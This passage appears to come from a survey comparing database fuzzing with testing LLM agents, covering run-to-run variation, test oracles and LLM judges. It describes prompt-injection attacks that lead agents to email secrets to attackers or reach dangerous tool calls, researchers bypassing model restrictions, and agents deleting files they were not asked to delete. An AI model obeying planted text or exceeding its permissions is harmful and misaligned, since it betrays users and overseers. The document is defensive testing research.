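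### The same task, run again

Even a prompt that works once may not work the next time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between repeated runs came from the models.

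Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task. The similarity of their tool sequences averaged 0.87, where 1 means both runs called the same tools in the same order. The similarity of their arguments averaged only 0.69, and fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings. These scores require exact matches, so "Alice" and "alice" count as different.

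The varying arguments were mostly harmless for ordinary users. Runs with similar tool sequences succeeded more often, but argument similarity had no significant relationship with task completion. A fuzzer, however, may need one exact string to reach a tool, so variation that a user wouldn't notice can ruin a test.

About 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps, partly because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones needed only three calls on average. The models are also old now (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the newest), and they ran at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

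Later models also vary from run to run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 200 questions, at a lower temperature. Although the agents could only search, retrieve or finish, they averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, depending on the model.

Even with the temperature set to zero, identical inputs can give different outputs. The software should always choose the most probable token, but the computed probabilities can vary slightly because the arithmetic involves rounding, and the rounding errors can depend on how the server splits up the work and which requests it processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that variation can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

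*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs, using 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 software tasks. In ten runs at temperature zero, the same agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, and temperature zero didn't make the results steadier. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

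Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than those overall scores do. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

Agents seem to vary more between runs on complicated tasks, because each extra decision gives them another chance to take a different route. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the largest differences between runs on tasks that involve several applications.

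Better models may be more consistent from run to run, but the evidence is mixed. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran a set of database tasks three times with each of three models. The outcome changed between runs on 21 or 22 tasks with two of the models, but on only seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. Outcome consistency was low for all 15, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run, but in a different order.

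### Reproducing a failure

A database tester can usually reproduce a crash by rerunning the query that caused it. With an agent, rerunning a saved prompt may reproduce the failure only some of the time. If the failure occurs in one run out of ten, a developer would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Fixes are also hard to confirm, because ten runs in a row would be clean about 35% of the time even if the change to the agent did nothing.

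Saving the tool calls along with the prompt makes faults in the tools much easier to reproduce. A developer can send the recorded call straight to the tool without running the model, provided the tool's files and accounts are in the same state as before. ChainFuzzer's reports include the sequence of calls for this kind of check. If the fault is in the model's choice of call, the tester has to run the agent repeatedly and report how often the fault occurs.

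### Deciding whether an input caused new behaviour

Variation between runs causes a different problem for fuzzers that look for new behaviour. Suppose an agent responds to a seed with one sequence of tools 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. VeriGrey runs the seed once and gets the common sequence. It then tries five rewrites of the text that don't change these probabilities. There is a 67% chance that at least one will produce the other sequence, and VeriGrey would keep that text as if the rewrite had caused the difference.

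The fuzzer would make this mistake only once for each sequence, because it remembers what it has seen. But an agent that makes many calls in varying order produces many rare sequences. Comparing sets of tools instead of sequences would remove some of this noise, but also much of the information. VeriGrey's ablation suggests that sequences are useful despite the noise.

A fuzzer could instead run every text several times and compare the results. Under VeriGrey's limit of 100 runs, running each text five times would allow only 20 texts. Repeating only the texts that seem new might use fewer runs.

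Variation between runs is less of a problem for directed fuzzers because they search for a fixed target. A lucky run can give a mediocre prompt a high score and waste some of the budget. But if a value reaches the sink once, the agent can certainly send it there. An attacker who can try many times may not care that the attack works only occasionally.

### Should a tester include the model?

The main reason to test the whole agent is that it shows what can happen in use. No prompt could reach most of the sink calls that Liu and colleagues sampled, and a developer with limited time would rather fix the ones an attacker can reach. Whole-agent tests also find faults that arise only when tools are combined. For example, a tool that downloads files and a tool that runs them may both work as documented, so a tester who examined each separately would find no fault.

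However, "reachable" can mean different things. ChainFuzzer writes its prompts to get the agent through a chain, and ordinary users don't usually tell an agent which tools to call. In 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities it found, the hostile value came from the user's message. This is serious for an agent that strangers can use over the internet, but much less so for one that runs on the user's computer with the user's permissions. In the other 140, the hostile value came from content that the agent's tools read, such as a web page, so an innocent user could be the victim.

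Testing tools on their own makes sense because any valid argument may eventually reach them. A developer may switch to a different model or connect the same tool to another agent. Even the current model isn't a dependable filter. The agents in the VIPER-MCP examples cleaned up hostile values at first but eventually let them through. Liu and colleagues had to overcome restrictions in the model or its instructions for 14 of their 34 vulnerabilities, but they exploited all 34. *ChainFuzzer* recommends putting checks in the tools themselves, for example by letting a tool contact only approved hosts.

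Direct tests also take much less time and computation and are easier to repeat, because a fuzzer like ToFu doesn't have to run a model for each call. VIPER-MCP takes an average of 15 minutes per server, mostly because it waits for language models. ChainFuzzer used about 121 million tokens on its 20 applications.

Testers could reasonably start by testing the tools directly, then look for prompts that lead an agent to the faults. VIPER-MCP already works roughly this way, with static analysis as the first step. Finding such a prompt is a good reason to fix a fault urgently, but the fault is still worth fixing if the search fails, because a different prompt, a different model or another run might succeed.

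## How does a tester recognise a failure when nothing crashes?

A tester needs an independent way to work out what the right outcome should have been. For databases, researchers derive it from the rules of SQL, so nobody has to write down the correct answer to each query. Agents have no such rules, and their testers mostly depend on a person or another language model to define a failure.

### Wrong rows from a database

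A database can leave a row out of a result without any sign of an error. Testers can run the same query on two databases and compare the results, as a tool called RAGS did in 1998, but SQL dialects differ too much for this to work well. Cockroach Labs, for example, found that it couldn't use PostgreSQL to check its own database because the two treat some queries slightly differently. Comparing results also misses bugs that both databases share.

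SQLancer instead checks a single database against the rules of SQL. Its two best-known methods both work on a table as small as this one, which has a single column, c0, and four rows:

| Value of c0 | Is `c0 IS NOT 1` true? | Is `c0 > 0` true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | False |
| 1 | False | True |
| 2 | True | True |
| NULL (no value) | True | Null |

A condition in SQL can be true, false or null, and null roughly means "unknown". Comparing a missing value with 0 gives null, but SQLite's IS NOT operator treats a missing value as not being 1.

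Rigger and Su (2020), in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, build a query that has to return one particular row:

1. SQLancer fills some tables with random data and picks a row, called the pivot row. Here it picks the row with NULL.
2. It generates a random condition and uses its own small interpreter to work out the condition's value for that row.
3. If the value is true, it keeps the condition. If it is false, it puts NOT in front. If it is null, it adds IS NULL, so `c0 > 0` becomes `(c0 > 0) IS NULL`.
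4. It asks the database for all rows that meet the condition. If the pivot row is missing, the database probably has a bug.

With the condition `c0 IS NOT 1`, SQLite failed to return the row where `c0` was NULL. The table had an index that covered only rows where `c0` had a value, and SQLite used it as if it contained every row that met the condition. The bug dated from 2013, and SQLite's developers classed it as critical.

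The interpreter can be simple because it handles one row at a time and can ignore indexes and query plans. But testers still have to reimplement every operator, and the check can't detect when the database returns a row it should have left out.

In an early version of the paper, Rigger and Su counted 99 real bugs in SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL (96 in the conference presentation). Of the 99 bugs, 61 showed up as missing rows and only 4 as crashes. The other 34 produced error messages that the statement SQLancer had run should not have caused, such as a report that the database file was corrupt.

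Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, split a query into three, for the rows where a condition is true, false and null. The combined results must match those of the same query without the condition, so the method doesn't need an interpreter. If column `c0` holds 0, 1, 2 and NULL, the three queries for `c0 > 0` return 1 and 2, then 0, then NULL, which together make up all four rows. The method also works for some calculations, such as the maximum, where the largest value in the whole table must equal the largest of the three partial maximums.

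Partitioning found 175 bugs in databases including MySQL, TiDB, SQLite and CockroachDB, and 77 of those bugs gave wrong results. It can miss a bug if the errors cancel out. For example, if a database consistently treated `0 > 0` as true, the affected row would move from one part to another and the total would still be right.

A third SQLancer method, NoREC, moves the condition out of the WHERE clause, so the database has to evaluate it for every row and can't use most of its optimisations. The number of rows for which the condition is true should equal the number of rows the original query returned. According to *DIRT* (2026), this method found 51 optimisation bugs.

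### Adding coverage feedback

Liang, Liu and Hu (2022), in *Detecting Logical Bugs of DBMS with Coverage-based Guidance*, combined these oracles with a coverage-guided fuzzer in a tool called SQLRight. It produces a test case with Squirrel's mutator, uses an oracle to generate an equivalent version, then runs both and compares the results. One oracle adds or removes an index, which should never change a result. This oracle exposed a bug in which SQLite returned the value 10 twice for a query that asked for distinct values.

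A query that fails is useless to such an oracle because there are no rows to compare. SQLRight therefore does more than Squirrel to keep queries valid:

- It builds its parser from each database's own grammar file.
- It fills in names one statement at a time and updates its records as it goes, so it won't use a column's old name after a statement has renamed the column.
- It lets the oracle lock parts of a query. NoREC needs a WHERE clause, so the mutator can change what the clause contains but can't delete it.
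- It removes features that can legitimately give different results, such as random numbers, the current time and limits on the number of rows.

Without the last step, SQLRight raised 177 false alarms on SQLite and MySQL. With it, there were 37.

SQLRight found 14 bugs that gave wrong results in SQLite over 60 days and 4 in MySQL over 7 days, but none in PostgreSQL over 14 days. In a 72-hour comparison, SQLRight found 12 such bugs, Squirrel found one when given the same oracles, and SQLancer found none. Researchers had already used SQLancer heavily on these databases and had probably found most of the bugs it could reach, so this result doesn't show that it is a poor tool. SQLancer's queries were valid far more often than SQLRight's (over 80% on SQLite, compared with about 30%) but less varied, as in the later comparison with SQLBull.

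The ablation on SQLite ran for 24 hours and counted bugs that gave wrong results:

| Version of SQLRight | Found with NoREC | Found with partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 2 |
| Keeps every mutant, whether or not it reaches new code | 2 | 0 |
| Mutates only the original seeds | 2 | 0 |
| Keeps a random 10% of mutants | 1 | 0 |
| Uses Squirrel's parser and its way of filling in names | 1 | 0 |

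Feedback helped SQLRight build up complicated queries. With it, the fuzzer reached new code with queries up to 25 mutations away from a seed, compared with at most 7 in the other versions. One of the SQLite bugs took 7 mutations, each of which reached new code.

Liang and colleagues conclude that validity contributes more than coverage, whereas Squirrel's ablation found the opposite. On SQLite, the evidence is a difference of one bug. The results on MySQL and PostgreSQL are more convincing, because Squirrel's parsers couldn't handle features that the oracles need and so produced no usable queries. Validity probably matters more here than in a search for crashes, because invalid queries can also cause crashes.

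### Checking what an agent has done

Testers can't make an agent's behaviour repeatable by removing a few functions, and the rules of language don't guarantee that two similar requests will lead to the same actions. One solution is to write a separate check for each task.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that VeriGrey later used, stores each simulated environment as ordinary data, such as an inbox, a calendar and a set of files, which the agent's tools read and change. Every user task has a function that checks the agent's answer and the data before and after the run to determine whether the agent did what the user asked. Every attacker's goal has a similar function, such as one that checks whether the agent emailed a security code to the attacker.

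These functions are ordinary code, so the same outcome always gets the same verdict. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because planted text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too.

People have to write these checks by hand. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker's goals, each with its own check and a reference sequence of tool calls. It also needed 74 simulated tools and invented emails, bookings and bank transactions. Combining each user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 security tests, so each check is used in several tests. But someone still has to write another function for each new goal, and Debenedetti and colleagues say that a larger benchmark may have to automate this step.

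Handwritten checks also detect only the failures that somebody anticipated. One attack goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack's recorded success rate was 0%, but it often did one of them. Few users would consider either outcome safe. A crash oracle is much broader because it detects any crash, whatever the cause.

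Checking only the final state can also miss a mistake made along the way. MedAgentBench tests agents on the de-identified medical records of 100 patients, and some of its tasks require the agent to look up a laboratory result before ordering treatment. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) removed the lookup from 38 correct runs and left the order unchanged, and the benchmark's grader still accepted all 38.

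### Generating requests from a tool's documentation

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tries to find failures without a handwritten check for each task. It looks for faults in a tool's documentation, such as a missing rule that leads a model to call the tool incorrectly. It searches for runtime errors and wrong answers separately.

For runtime errors, ToolFuzz first fuzzes the tool directly to find arguments that make it fail. A language model reads the documentation, discards arguments that clearly don't suit the tool, and writes a natural request containing one of the remaining arguments. ToolFuzz gives this request to an agent and records whether the tool fails again. In one example, a map tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit missing from its documentation.

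ToolFuzz found 41 distinct runtime errors with 3,297 requests in a test on 32 public tools and a set of specially written ones. Two simpler methods, which asked GPT-4o for requests that might break the tool, found 38 and 42 errors but needed 28,824 and 20,440 requests. Milev and colleagues report no false positives for runtime errors, since an error message is easy to detect. But an error message doesn't always mean that the tool is faulty. The map tool did what its developer intended, and the fault was in the documentation.

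Wrong answers are harder to detect. ToolFuzz looks for them as follows:

1. A language model writes several versions of one request, such as asking for a grocery store near San Jose and a supermarket near "SJ USA".
2. ToolFuzz runs the agent on each version and checks whether the tool received the same arguments.
3. It checks whether the tool returned the same results.
4. A language model answers the request several times without the tool, and ToolFuzz compares the most common answer with the agent's.
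5. If all three checks fail, ToolFuzz reports an error.

The map tool returned ten shops for the supermarket and none for the grocery store. In another case, an agent that was asked for cancer papers from 2020 got one from 2024, because the search tool's documentation didn't explain how to specify a date.

Like partitioning, this method compares related runs instead of requiring a known answer. But a map service may return different shops for two similar phrases, whereas SQL guarantees that the three parts of a query add up to the whole.

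Milev and colleagues checked every reported wrong answer by hand. Of ToolFuzz's 1,156 reports, 622 were real errors and 534 were false, a false-discovery rate of 46%. The simpler methods had rates of 91% and 92% and found only 11 and 15 real errors. ToolFuzz was a large improvement, but a developer would still waste nearly half the time spent checking its reports. The experiments don't show how many wrong answers it missed. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model would probably give better reference answers.

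### How reliable are language models as judges?

Many testers now give a language model a record of the agent's run and ask whether anything went wrong. This takes much less work than writing a check for every task, but its reliability depends heavily on what testers show the model and what they ask it to look for.

Ghafouri tested this by adding one known error to correct runs on MedAgentBench, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Six open-weight models judged 416 faulty runs and the correct runs they came from. The main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty runs that the judges flagged minus the share of matching correct runs that they flagged. A judge that flags everything therefore scores zero. These are the results when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

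| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Tool calls as well | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Tool calls and the tools' responses | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| All of these and the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The tools' responses helped the judges a lot, presumably because a judge can't tell whether a dose is right without the laboratory result. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value, perhaps because they accepted the agent's account of what it had read.

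Together, the judges and a rule-based checker with access to the full medical record detected 97% of the errors. That figure is probably too high, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs. The judges were weaker than today's leading models.

Model judges agree well with people when they have specific written criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement on individual criteria. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge a list of subgoals for each task and reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement also depends on the model used as the judge. In *PAUSE* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people more often than GPT-5-mini did, especially on hard tasks.

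When most runs are good, a judge can agree with people on most of them and still miss most of the failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that their company built to take food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects. The missed defects included cases where the agent wrongly treated items as being in the customer's basket.

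The judge had recorded many such problems, however. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about baskets or order confirmations. Its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of these notes under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores in any case, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. This result comes from one company's system and reflects how the company used the judge more than what a language model can detect.

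An LLM judge can also flag safe behaviour as unsafe. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, people checked the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On responses that used memory, it missed only 2 of 177 unsafe ones but flagged 112 safe ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews every report, but a fuzzer that stops or changes direction whenever its oracle reports a failure would often be reacting to a false alarm.

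### What did the user permit?

All the database oracles in this section work because a query and the contents of the tables determine which results are correct. The tester doesn't need to know who wrote the query or why. If someone runs a statement that deletes every order, the database is correct to delete them all, even if the person meant to delete only one. Databases do have permissions, but an administrator states them in a formal language and the engine enforces them.

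A tool's schema may require an email to have a recipient and a body, but it doesn't specify who should receive which information. Suppose an agent sends a sales report to an outside address. This is correct if the user asked for it and a serious failure if the instruction came from a web page. The call, the tool's response and the final state of the mailbox could be identical in both cases, so a test oracle that checks only these can't distinguish the correct action from the failure.

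Whether a dangerous-looking action is a failure depends on what the task requested. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often coding agents overstep their instructions. Deleting a file is the task in some of its tests and a violation in others, so it compares the files before and after each run with what the task requested. On file-management tasks, one agent running GPT-5 deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete in 24% of cases. A rule against all deletions would have flagged correct runs too, and a schema check would have missed all the unrequested deletions.

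Comparing runs with and without the planted text doesn't remove the need for a statement of permission, because the tester still has to decide which differences the user would accept. If the text makes the agent send an extra email, something has probably gone wrong. But users often want an agent to act on what it reads. One AgentDojo task, for example, is to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the payment details from that file, so a different bill should lead to a different payment.

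Testers have therefore started to write permissions down. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) gives its judge a list of the tools each agent may use and the limits on those tools' arguments. ToFu gets some of the same information from tool descriptions, though a description can't cover what a particular user wants. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks where the arguments or results can prove a violation, and a language model where the request needs interpretation.

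An agent's action can be a failure even if the user asked for it. For example, a customer might ask a shop's agent for another customer's address, which the shop's owner would not allow it to share. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), judges separately assess whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and whether the action was unsafe in itself, even if the user had asked for it.
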